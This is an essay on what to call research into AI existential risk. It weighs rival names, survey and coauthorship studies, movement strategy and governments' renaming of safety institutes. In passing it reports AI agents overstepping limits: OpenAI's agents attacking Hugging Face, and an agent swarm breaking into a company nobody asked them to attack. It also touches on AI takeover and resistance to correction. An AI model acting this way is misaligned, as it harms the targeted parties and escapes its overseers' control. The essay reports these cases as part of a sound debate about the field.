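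Harding and Kirk-Giannini are probably right that extinction alone doesn't unite what AI safety researchers now do. But a concept does better on the test if it fits the present field, and people who want a separate name often think the present field is the problem. Krueger could agree that Harding and Kirk-Giannini's concept explains what he had in common with his colleague Yarin Gal and still want a word for what he and Gal did not share.

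For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the "Safe Scenario", people rank projects only by how much harm they expect them to prevent, and governments consult experts according to how much they know about preventing harm. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. In the "Engineering Scenario", any harm counts, but only engineers' methods are acceptable. The philosophers expect the last two communities to do worse, because both would automatically give low priority to some projects that might have prevented a great deal of harm.

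Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow definition encourages gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a present-day model, and only one says that the result will help with more powerful systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that team is doing AI safety. People who already believe in catastrophic risk are the most likely to make that claim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn of safety-washing, since a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation that would work now.

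Someone like Soares, who fears that methods tested on weak systems will fail on the first dangerous one, would take the extra sentence seriously, because on that view the value of the research depends largely on whether its results will carry over to stronger systems. A community that ranked projects by the harm they prevent would have to ask the same question. The philosophers' complaint is stronger against funders who accept the sentence without checking it than against those who ask for a good answer.

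### Would extinction lose its priority?

An obvious worry about the broad definition is that it would draw people and money away from preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that in the Safe Scenario, work on catastrophic harm would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, and otherwise giving it priority was a mistake. They suspect that it does not prevent more harm, but they do not claim to have shown this.

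That suspicion matters a lot, because ranking by expected harm could easily favour work on extinction. About 8 billion people are alive, so a project that reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation. That is ten times as many as a project that corrected a biased medical system and was certain to prevent 800 deaths. But if the first project reduced the chance by only one in a billion, it would save eight lives in expectation, a hundredth as many as the medical project.

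These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction. The harm from bias is easier to observe but not always easier to compare, since much of it is lost income, lost opportunities or humiliation. The first project also looks far better if we count the people who would never be born after an extinction. Two communities could therefore adopt the Safety Conception and agree on the field's name, rank projects honestly by merit, and still disagree completely about how to spend their money.

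A budget might be a better place for the dispute, since people can argue about it with evidence. But this depends on a broad field ranking projects by merit, as the Safe Scenario assumes. The comparison is therefore between a broad field that works perfectly and narrow fields that stick to their restrictions. In real fields, fashion, funders and reviewers' tastes also affect which projects get support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work is much easier to do and to judge when it concerns systems that exist. In a broad field, researchers who need publications might drift towards those systems for that reason alone, even if work on superintelligence would prevent more harm. Funders with a strong interest in extinction could pull the field the other way, also for reasons that have little to do with merit.

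The two philosophers argue for a broad meaning of "AI safety", and they say their arguments also apply to any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. They would object to "AI existential safety" as much as to the Catastrophic Conception if the term marked off a field with sharp boundaries.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case that AI safety should not be only about extinction, but their arguments do not quite rule out giving one part of it its own name and experts. Cancer research has both, and heart disease is still part of medicine. Cancer specialists can work without comparing every project in medicine, although someone setting a national research budget does need to look across the whole field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also allow a single project to belong to several disciplines, so a study of deception in AI could count as both AI safety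 and existential-risk work.

They are more persuasive about the drawbacks of a hard boundary between the two kinds of work. They want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to publish and present in the same places. They also want researchers who study deception by AI to draw on what others know about misinformation, and they oppose separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at companies. Most of this is compatible with a separate name for existential-risk work, as long as the people doing that work keep reading other researchers' work and collaborating with them.

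### What researchers publish, and with whom

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) challenge the view that work on AI safety must involve existential risk. They think this view would exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field and provoke resistance to safety measures from people who do not believe in extinction scenarios.

They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023, looking for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They then followed citations from 11 influential papers. This produced 2,783 candidates. After reading titles, abstracts and finally whole papers, they kept 383, removing papers that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI and those too specific to a single application.

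Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the dangers in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a classifier makes mistakes because some of its training examples are mislabelled. The least common was "undesirable behaviour". Their examples of that type, which come closest to the concerns of existential-risk work, were whether a machine would let people correct it and what might happen if it could modify its own code.

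This is good evidence that a large body of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but poor evidence of how common each concern is. Searching for "robust" was bound to turn up many papers on noise, and the review mostly left out preprints and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the writing on extinction appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps and say a comprehensive study would include the forums. The search is also three years old, and researchers have had far more capable systems to study since.

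In a larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked at who works with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then checked whether each paper was relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and as mixed if it matched both.

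| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors of at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

The pure safety and mixed papers together make up 3.4% of the original collection, which gives a rough upper limit on extinction research at the conferences. Many of these papers must be about other subjects, since Roytburg and Miller count methods for seeing inside models and the security of present-day systems as safety research. Work on extinction was therefore probably a very small part of the research published there, unless the keywords missed a great deal of it.

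Roytburg and Miller connected safety and ethics researchers who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within the same group, compared with about half if researchers had chosen partners at random. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because each collaboration between the groups counts once in the total but is included in both groups' figures.

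The links between the two communities depend on few people. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85% of these links. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one community rose from 83.1% to 90.7%.

Yet more than half of the authors in the network were mixed, so the two communities look less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests. The three percentages are consistent with each other if every collaborator was classed as either safety or ethics. In that case, the mixed authors were either left out of the calculation or assigned to one side. If they were left out, the figure covers less than half of the researchers. If they were assigned to a side, many of the people counted on one side had also written about the other's subjects.

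The separation between safety and ethics research also doesn't show that a shared name would bring the two groups together. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. People with such different training might rarely write papers together whatever they called themselves. The two groups could learn from each other, since both study how to make AI's decisions understandable and how people can supervise it. A joint conference or grant seems a more direct way to encourage that than a change of name.

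### Who took the word from whom?

The separation has made the argument over the name more bitter. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that many people in AI ethics make against existential-risk work. It holds that concern about unlikely future disasters draws talent, money and attention away from present harms, which fall most heavily on marginalised communities, and so delays justice for those communities.

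Existential-risk researchers dispute the word "unlikely". Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander uses the survey to argue against the claim that AI companies invented the danger, which some people think they did to distract the public from plagiarism and water use. The survey is strong evidence that the worry is sincere and widely shared, but it does not fully refute the distraction argument, because even a sincere warning can take attention from other problems.

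Critics of AI ethics have their own complaints. One, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that an engineer asked for "justice" or "inclusivity" may not know clearly what to change in a model. Yudkowsky was more hostile. He told Albergotti that most people who study AI bias had been very scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they were broadening every word for anti-extinction work to kill that work. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* gives a similar history, in which people with smaller concerns co-opted the name "AI safety" for its intellectual authority, and those worried about extinction gave it up to avoid a public fight.

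Yudkowsky offered his explanation as a guess, and there are simpler ones. Anyone who reads "AI safety" without knowing the term's history will assume that it covers harm from AI in general. If Krueger is right that existential-risk researchers adopted the term to make their concerns respectable, they also encouraged this broad reading and can hardly blame other people for taking the term literally.

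Someone who loses a job because of a biased hiring system, or whom the police arrest after a false facial recognition match, may reasonably feel unsafe. If experts reserve the word "safety" for extinction, they seem to be telling that person that the harm matters less. Leveson's definition supports a broader use of the word, since she lets the people with a stake in a system decide which losses are unacceptable. The history supports it too, because Amodei began with two failures involving bias when he explained his interest in safety in 2016.

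A defender of separate names could answer that a different name need not mean a lower rank. The United States has one agency for workplace safety and another for workplace discrimination, and few people conclude that discrimination matters less than physical injury. This reply works for harms such as an unfair loan decision, but it works less well when discrimination causes physical injury. If a diagnostic system misses skin cancer more often in people with dark skin, the result is both unequal and deadly, and a doctor would call it a safety problem. A name like "AI existential safety" avoids this difficulty because it specifies one kind of safety and leaves the general word free for others to use.

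Safety engineers were using the word "safety" first. They charge that people worried about superintelligence took it from a discipline that had kept aircraft and medicines safe for decades, then showed little regard for what that discipline had learned. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make a mild version of this argument. They think the recent focus on existential risk may have overshadowed decades of technical progress on reliable systems, and they want AI safety to reconnect with its roots in engineering. Other researchers treat AI safety as continuous with safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list many examples, including 2022 work by Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues.

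It is fair to object to borrowing the word "safety" without its methods. But surgeons, food inspectors and lifeguards also use the word, so engineers have no exclusive claim to it. Engineers' methods are also incomplete for existential-risk work because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, traditional safety engineering has nothing comparable to an autonomous machine that pursues its own goals. Returning the word to engineers would not make existential-risk work any milder either, because engineers rank eliminating a hazard above every way of guarding against it.

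### A big tent or a small one

Campaigners have to decide how many concerns to group under one name, even if researchers do not. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued in 2026 that a broader base might be the only way for the AI safety field to get what it wants. It described a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The crowd was mostly male and nearly all white, and some of the signs would have confused passers-by. A movement that also talked about jobs or surveillance could recruit from a much larger group.

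A broader movement might repel some of the people it needs. A reader responding on Transformer wanted to win over the populist right as well as the left. The reader thought that mass unemployment and extinction would both frighten conservatives if campaigners described them in conservatives' own terms, but not if AI became one more item in a long list of left-wing causes. The reader added that a purely left-wing movement would not persuade a right-wing government. This is a reason to choose a coalition's concerns carefully, but it does not require the members to share a name, since trade unions and churches can march together without sharing one.

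Warnings about extinction reached a much wider audience that autumn. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Some people took such warnings as proof of imminent danger, and others as marketing. In October the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the warnings are sincere but wrong, and that they harm AI safety.

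Narayanan and Kapoor do agree with existential-risk researchers that society spends far too little on protection against catastrophe, and they think this is true with or without superintelligence. A 2019 report estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for a pandemic for one or two dollars per person a year, but governments did not pay for it then and have paid only a fraction of what is needed since. Narayanan and Kapoor also think cybersecurity experts hardly consider the possibility that the whole internet could collapse. Amodei has warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet, and they find his wording somewhat exaggerated but think the possibility deserves study.

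They reject treating each of these dangers as an "AI safety" problem to solve by methods such as alignment. They see AI as something that makes existing risks worse. If AI makes it easier to start a pandemic, much of the answer is better vaccines and disease monitoring, which would also help against natural outbreaks. On this view, some of the most serious subjects in AI safety belong with public health and cybersecurity, where people already have the right skills. That would divide the field differently from both Yudkowsky, who separates extinction from everything else, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want one field to cover all harm from AI.

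Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the media favour stories about extinction over better-supported concerns. When the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and other incidents came to light in the summer, they drew only a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation drew far more. But this is weak evidence that one subject crowded out the other, because the public had ignored the attacks before Coxon resigned. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer a better explanation for the lack of interest. News of hacking appears every day, these attacks did no known harm to ordinary people, and only about half a percent of Americans name AI or technology as the country's most important problem. Attention to extinction might even have led some people to hear about the attacks for the first time.

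The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had already responded to an earlier article setting out Narayanan and Kapoor's general view. It disputes, among other claims, that people can label certain dangers "speculative risk" and then give them low priority. The objection matters for the name because a risk may be speculative only in the sense that it has not happened yet. For example, a swarm of AI agents breaking into a company that nobody had asked them to attack was speculative in 2023, but an incident report described such a break-in in 2026.

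One such case does not show that every speculative danger will come true, and extinction is a much larger step than a break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be about as important as the industrial revolution, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks that superintelligence is possible and that controlling it without aligning it would not be enough. People who accept the first forecast would think a separate name for preventing extinction mostly draws attention to a mistake, while those who accept the second need a name for work they consider urgent and unlike the rest of AI safety.

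## The rival names compared

There are at least half a dozen alternative names for existential-risk work. The ideal name would refer only to existential risk and would leave open the option of not building superintelligence. A stranger would understand it, a government minister could say it in public, and it would keep its meaning as more people used it. No candidate does well on all these criteria. A name that is both attractive and stable is especially hard to find, because other people will want to use an attractive name for their own work.

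### "AI alignment"

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the idea of alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Stuart Russell later coined "value alignment" for the problem of matching an AI's preferences to human ones. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein, both at MIRI, described a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals as "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned".

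Yudkowsky liked the word "alignment" because it made good behaviour part of the ordinary job of building an advanced AI. He thought "AI safety" understated this. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", he wrote, since keeping a bridge up is part of building one. He thought another candidate, the "control problem", sounded as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it.

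People disagreed from the start about how much "alignment" covered. Yudkowsky once defined it as the whole subject of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used it much more narrowly, to mean that an AI is *trying* to do what its operators want. He later called this "intent alignment". He thought the broad definition was very bad because it would include AI ethics, and even research on making AI more capable, whenever that work improved the outcome.

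For several years the disagreement hardly mattered, because few people outside the community used the word. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* attributes the change to GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of internet text, so it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" had to write a short list of fruits with their translations and leave the last translation blank for GPT-3 to fill in with "pomme". Alignment techniques turned GPT-3 into a product that anyone could use, and a problem that many AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense suddenly became central to their field.

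Researchers then began using "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want. Krueger points out that the original problem was to get an AI to *want* to do what people want. An AI with good goals can still fail because it doesn't know how to do the job.

The newer meaning soon dominated technical writing. The survey *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) observes that work on aligning language models often concerns tuning them to follow instructions, respect human values and stay within guardrails. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists a harsher description among intuitive arguments for and against alignment research: researchers have reduced human values to the preferences that matter to businesses. *Safety without alignment* (2023) complains that people in technology had begun to confuse alignment with safety. It considers alignment only one way to make AI safe,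 and probably not the best.

Krueger thinks existential-risk researchers make a related mistake when they equate solving alignment with preventing extinction. One reason is that an AI might have good goals without anyone being able to tell. Developers train an AI by trial and error, much as people train dogs with treats, instead of programming its goals directly, so they cannot simply look up which goals it has learned. Krueger argues that when a company calls its model aligned, it means only that the model seems to the company to be aligned.

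An aligned AI also has to be aligned with somebody. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts a system as aligned if it is trying to behave as its developer intends, and notes that alignment could make the system more dangerous if the developer means harm. Krueger worries that AI might serve companies that care about profit, or a small group planning a coup. He has also suggested that making AI moderately better aligned might mainly increase demand for it.

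Some existential-risk work involves no alignment. Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that supports an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on AI development. Calling that "alignment" would be odd, because the word suggests there will be a machine to align. Soares has used the word for his own work and still wants a ban, so working on alignment is compatible with supporting a ban, but a newcomer would not guess that from the word.

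A minister could easily say "alignment", but people new to the term would struggle to interpret it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, object that it suggests lining up two well-defined things, which skips over whether AI should follow people's stated goals, their interests or their values, and what to do when people want different things. They also find it euphemistic to call a biased decision about someone's job or credit score a "misalignment".

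*AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes two terms to replace "alignment". "Aimability" means getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. By the post's estimate, almost all technical alignment work concerns aimability. The distinction is useful to researchers, but neither word refers to extinction, and both would need explaining to people outside the field.

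### "AI existential safety" and "AGI safety"

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) would use "AI safety" for preventing harm on any scale, from a single car crash upwards, and "existential safety" for preventing human extinction. According to Krueger's *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, people popularised the narrower term to fight the dilution of "AI safety".

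Critch and Krueger thought that research on self-driving cars could contribute to existential safety if its methods also worked on much more powerful systems. If the methods worked only on weak systems, they might make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. Present problems of fairness and accountability could also become matters of existential safety once AI had enough influence over the world. People would probably pursue many of the 29 research directions in *ARCHES* for other reasons anyway. "Existential safety" therefore describes a purpose that many kinds of research might serve, which partly answers Harding and Kirk-Giannini's worry about cutting existential-risk work off from related research.

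"Existential safety" also leaves more room for the option of not building AI. The full phrase in the title of *ARCHES*, "human existential safety", names the people to protect, while "lawnmower safety" names a product they will keep using. It resembles "public safety", which a city can protect by closing a bridge. Krueger explicitly counts governance and international coordination as ways to increase existential safety.

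The main trouble with "AI existential safety" is that people shorten it. AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* defines "AI safety" as preventing harm from AI, but explains that the site uses the term for existential risks. It adds that people sometimes say "AI existential safety" when they want to be specific. In a discussion of Krueger's distinction, one forum commenter complained that listeners drop "existential" and take the remaining "AI safety" to mean self-driving cars. "Existential" is also the hardest part of the name for newcomers, who may not know whether it refers to extinction, a wider loss of humanity's prospects, or existentialist philosophy.

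Richard Ngo faced this choice when he was naming his introduction to the subject. A reader who agreed with *ARCHES* that "AI safety" was misleading suggested "AI existential safety", but also passed on a colleague's view that no field has a three-word name, although natural language processing does. Ngo chose "AGI safety". He reasoned that AGI would have such large effects that existential safety would be the default kind to worry about, and that putting "extinction" in the title would make the work seem strange even to people in the field. Ngo asked who was talking about medium-sized risks from AGI, and another reader replied that he was. That reader had written about catastrophes that might kill 10 million people, which is far short of extinction.

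Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the dangers of AGI, made a fuller case for "AGI safety" when Soares criticised the word "safety" in 2022. Byrnes called "AGI safety" plausibly the least bad option. He said people were already using "alignment" for making very weak AI obey, and that they took it to exclude useful work such as testing an AI in a sealed environment. He argued that "AGI" at least implied a certain level of power, so a team could not easily claim success by making something harmless and useless.

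Byrnes's definition of AGI safety excludes some ways that AGI might kill everyone. If a murderer used an obedient AGI to destroy humanity, Byrnes would not count that as a failure of AGI safety. He admits that this sounds odd, but compares it with "nuclear weapons safety", which covers accidental explosions but not authorised launches. He considers deliberate misuse a real problem, but treats it as separate from AGI safety.

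"AGI safety" also leaves out dangerous AI that is not general. Byrnes considers this an advantage because he does not expect narrower systems to transform the world. Critch and Krueger disagree, arguing that an AI might cause human extinction without being general, superintelligent or even as capable as a person, in which case the name would direct attention to only some of the dangerous systems.

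In 2022 Byrnes acknowledged that his argument would be in trouble if "AGI" lost its meaning, but he had not seen much sign of that. By January 2025, Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium Magazine article *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* listed definitions ranging from a practically omniscient computer to a chatbot that usually doesn't hallucinate. Although "AGI" sounds technical and originally had a fairly specific meaning, that meaning broadened within a few years.

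### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Yudkowsky coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name that nobody could take to mean work on self-driving cars. legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, a dictionary entry based on Wiktionary, dates the term to 2023, though it may be older. It was in use by 21 March that year, when MIRI (2023) published a post about a neglected kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". A forum commenter quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that "AI safety" had come to mean short-term, fundable and "relatable" topics with links to the academic left. Landau-Taylor describes the new name as an attempt to find one that other groups could not take over.

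A stranger understands "notkilleveryoneism" immediately. The name also has no bias towards building superintelligence, since not building one is an obvious way to stop it from killing everyone. But it is hard to imagine a finance minister announcing £100 million for notkilleveryoneism, and the joke in the name makes the subject easier to dismiss, as "Friendly AI" once did.

Some people who take the danger very seriously think the name is inaccurate. One critic argued that even if AI took over the world, it would probably not kill everybody, though it might well kill more than a billion people, because it might be slightly kind or might gain something by keeping some people alive. Yudkowsky himself has mentioned that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. The critic compared the name to "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-the-US-ism". Someone who wants to stop Vladimir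 Putin from gaining power may fear a terrible war, but would mislead people by choosing a label that suggests he would kill every American.

A person can work to prevent something without expecting it to happen, as fire inspectors do, so using the name does not strictly imply that everyone would die. The critic objects to its emphasis, because if extinction is only one of several likely disasters, a name that mentions nothing else misrepresents what its users fear. The name also leaves out futures in which people survive but machines permanently dominate them, though it exactly fits Critch's narrower definition of existential risk.

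### Accidents, security and friendliness

"AI accident" is a much gentler proposal. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price quoted Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as saying that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. A later forum post, *Proposal*, recommends calling the danger from unaligned AI "accident risk". It suggests using the phrase alongside "existential risk", mainly to contrast accidents with deliberate misuse.

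The post argues through an invented conversation between Alice, a newcomer, and Bob, who worries about extinction. In the first version, Alice keeps assuming that Bob means misuse. He mentions the old fear that a nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere, then tries a technical term, but neither helps. In the second version, Bob says he is worried about accidents. Alice thinks of car crashes and factories, asks whether laboratories need to do more testing, and soon thinks of nuclear tests and biohazards on her own. The writer estimates the chance that she will look further into the subject at about 10% in the first version and 30% in the second. These figures are also invented, so the dialogue illustrates a hypothesis about newcomers but doesn't test it.

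"Accident" is an attractive word because people already know how to think about accidents. They don't accept a factory owner's good intentions as a substitute for guards on the machines. The word also puts small and large failures on one scale, which includes a share-price crash caused by trading software, a household robot that cooks the cat for dinner, and a superintelligence with a badly specified goal. Someone who doubts the last example can still agree about the others.

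"Accident" is a poor name for existential risk because it also covers minor mishaps. A researcher asked to support "preventing AI accidents" might agree while thinking only of robots bumping into furniture. The apparent agreement would end once someone mentioned extinction, and the researcher might feel tricked.

One reader of *Proposal* objected that "accident" implies a safe default with occasional departures, whereas people who fear superintelligence expect disaster unless developers find a narrow safe path. The same reader still thought the word was a reasonable way to start a conversation with the public. Leveson would call an unplanned loss an accident however likely it was, but a newcomer may not know her definition. Another reader thought the situation sounded more like war, because although an accident might let a hostile intelligence into the world, people would then face an opponent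 that had decided to destroy them. The reader added that the people who let it in would be doing so on purpose, hoping to get rich.

"AI security" fits that picture better because security is about defending against opponents. It also has more prestige than safety or ethics. One commenter who preferred it also expected security researchers' methods to be more useful. After American politicians and technology companies attacked "AI safety" as woke, some people adopted "AI security" instead.

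The usual objection to "AI security" is that security deals with human attackers. A second commenter said that boat security keeps thieves from stealing the boat, while boat safety keeps passengers from falling off. On this view, existential-risk work is mostly about safety. The first commenter replied that advanced AI is itself an opponent, because "the boat is thinking" and can try to outwit people, unlike a wet deck or a stormy sea.

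That is a good reply to the claim that "security" is the wrong kind of word, but the word is still not specific, because stolen passwords and leaked model files are security problems too. Nor does it clearly favour not building, since governments sometimes respond to a security threat by banning a weapon and sometimes by racing to build it first. Landau-Taylor predicts that warnings about superintelligence will lead to a race. He argues that whenever anyone has convinced the US government of a new technology's importance in the past hundred years, it has pushed research forward for military purposes. His prediction is about the warnings in general, but a name that makes the subject a matter for defence ministries seems likely to make that response easier.

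A reader of Krueger's *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* argued that "friendliness", the oldest name, is still the best word and the best concept. The reader wrote that a "safe human" is a delusion from an ant's point of view, because people have far too much power over ants to be safe for them. An ant also wouldn't need people to share its goals, as long as they were friendly to ants. The reader also liked that friendliness is an active choice to be kind, while "aligned" and "safe" sound like passive conditions.

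A superintelligence might be dangerous to people simply because it was powerful, as people are to ants. Friendliness may not be enough to prevent this, since a person who is fond of ants can still pour concrete over a nest without noticing it. "Friendly AI" also describes the machine that its supporters hope to build, so it is no better than "alignment" as a name for campaigns against building one.

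| Name | Existential risk only? | Room for not building? | Clear to a stranger, sayable by a minister? | Has it kept its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | No | Little | Sayable but unclear | No |
| AI existential safety | Yes | Yes | Sayable, but "existential" needs explaining | Yes, when people say it in full |
| AGI safety | Mostly | Some | Sayable, but "AGI" needs explaining | Partly |
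| AI notkilleveryoneism | Nearly | Yes | Clear but not sayable | Mostly, among few users |
| AI accidents | No | Some | Yes | Broad from the start |
| AI security | No | Some, but it may encourage a race | Yes | Broad from the start |
| Friendly AI | No | Little | Sayable but whimsical | Mostly, among few users |

"AI existential safety" does best overall in the table. But the table gives each column equal weight, and a campaigner with 30 seconds to talk to a voter may care more about the fourth column than all the others combined.

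### Why "doomer" stuck

While existential-risk researchers argued about what to call their work, their opponents began calling them "doomers". The word already meant someone with a bleak view of problems such as climate change or overpopulation, and it sounds like "boomer", a mocking word for older people. TechTarget describes "AI doomerism" as a term that people use more often as an insult than to describe their own views.

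Some staff at charitable funders and research groups in Berkeley have used "doomer" among themselves without hostility, as shorthand for a real cluster of opinions. But one critic of the word, who had assumed it meant someone who put the chance of doom above about 80%, asked around at a party and found that other people defined it differently. In a forum post, the critic also argues that the label turns an estimate that people can revise into an identity they defend.

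"Doomer" describes a forecast rather than a kind of work. It fits someone who puts the chance of extinction at 95% and does nothing about it, but not someone who puts it at 5% and spends a career trying to reduce it. It therefore misdescribes many of the people who work on existential risk. It also invites the easy reply that gloomy people have always predicted the end of the world.

The word "doomers" survives mostly because people need a short name for the group. Landau-Taylor apologises for using it but says he knows of no other clear, short name. Another writer said that when he wrote "AI safety", people told him the term now belonged to somebody else, and when he wrote "doomers", they told him he was being rude. He chose "doomers" because he would rather be rude than inaccurate, but said he would gladly switch once the group agreed on a name for itself. He pointed out that people were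 spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, and that others were bound to talk about it.

His complaint is fair, and most of the official candidates don't address it, because they name a field and English has no convenient way to turn "AI existential safety" into a word for a person. The suggested replacements have their own faults. "AI pessimist" would include Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are as critical of talk about extinction as they are of the AI industry. A commenter in *What's in a name* recalls another search for an alternative that ended with "AI prepper", which makes people sound like survivalists.

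### Do names wear out?

Landau-Taylor's history of the movement suggests that renaming it is not worth the effort. After losing "AI safety" to other groups, he writes, people worried about extinction moved to "AI alignment" and lost that too. "Notkilleveryoneism" was supposed to end the pattern, but it failed to catch on. In 2022, Soares worried that "alignment" was sliding backwards on a "semantic treadmill". If every successful name is lost to other groups, a movement that keeps renaming itself gives up years of recognition each time for only a short period of clarity.

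A name that attracts money and respect gives other people a reason to use it for their own work. According to one participant in the debate about "AI accidents", when governments began funding nanotechnology in the 2000s, chemists relabelled ordinary chemistry to qualify. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, as long as the name plausibly covers the new work and using it brings a benefit.

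"Alignment" supports the argument less well than it first appears to. Landau-Taylor describes outsiders taking over a name that had belonged to people worried about extinction. But a commenter in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* doubts that "AI alignment" ever referred exclusively to existential risk, even though people on the forum LessWrong usually meant that. Christiano made a similar point about Yudkowsky's broad definition. If "alignment" covers anything that makes AI turn out well, people who use it that way have little reason to object when others include their own ideas of a good outcome.

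Work within the field also helped stretch the meaning of "alignment". In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, which AI companies later used to make language models follow instructions. Engineers who called this "alignment" were using the right word, because alignment researchers had helped to invent the technique. The meaning changed because part of the work became useful to people with no interest in extinction risk. Krueger's explanation, which begins with GPT-3, therefore seems better than Landau-Taylor's.

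Any name for the technical problem, whether "alignment", "aimability" or "control", would probably have come to describe commercial work too, because companies can sell models that follow instructions. A name for the purpose of the work is less likely to be used that way, since a company cannot easily sell a reduction in the chance of human extinction.

Names can also recover some of their meaning. Krueger thinks that people again use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, although it still covers other concerns. A name may be worth having even if it lasts only a few years. "AI safety" brought researchers into the field while its meaning was changing, and they stayed after it changed.

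People who still hope for a durable name often recommend one that is specific, unattractive or both. "AGI" was fairly specific, but its meaning stretched anyway because companies like to announce that they are close to AGI. An unattractive name gives people less reason to borrow it. Few researchers would put "extinction" in the title of a paper about chatbot politeness. Yarin Gal was content to call his work AI safety but did not call it AI existential safety. He is only one example, but a name needs this kind of reluctance to last.

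"Notkilleveryoneism" is weaker evidence for blunt names than its supporters might like. It may have kept its meaning because it is so blunt, or because too few people use it for anyone to have bothered stretching it. Also, legost.in's dictionary entry already defines it as AI safety that prevents harms "such as" literal human extinction, which leaves some room for other harms.

An unattractive name also repels people the movement wants, including officials and researchers who might have come to share its concerns. One forum commenter thought clever wording couldn't solve this problem. The commenter wrote that people who want a mainstream term that reliably means catastrophic risk have to make the idea itself mainstream, and should expect either a period of dilution or continued obscurity. The commenter feared that even "catastrophic risk" might come to include accidents that kill dozens of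 people, and considered "existential risk" a safer choice.

Krueger would reserve "existential safety" for the problem and the community that wants to solve it, and have researchers describe their technical work literally. He thinks nobody can yet say exactly which technical research will help, so he would rather people argued about that openly than settled it with a label. A researcher who studies what happens inside language models could then say so, and give existential safety as the reason. If a company later used the same methods to improve a commercial chatbot, the methods' name might take on new associations, but the researcher would still have a term for the purpose of the work.

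## How governments and companies adopted and dropped the word

Governments began to use "AI safety" in official titles in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They have since removed it from many of the best-known ones. A body might change its name because its work has changed, its work might change because of the new name, or a new government might change both. Comparing each body's stated tasks before and after the renaming helps distinguish these explanations.

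| Date | Old name | New name | Change in stated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | Stops focusing on bias, starts a team on criminal misuse |
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute (US) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Gives more attention to foreign rivals and foreign regulation |
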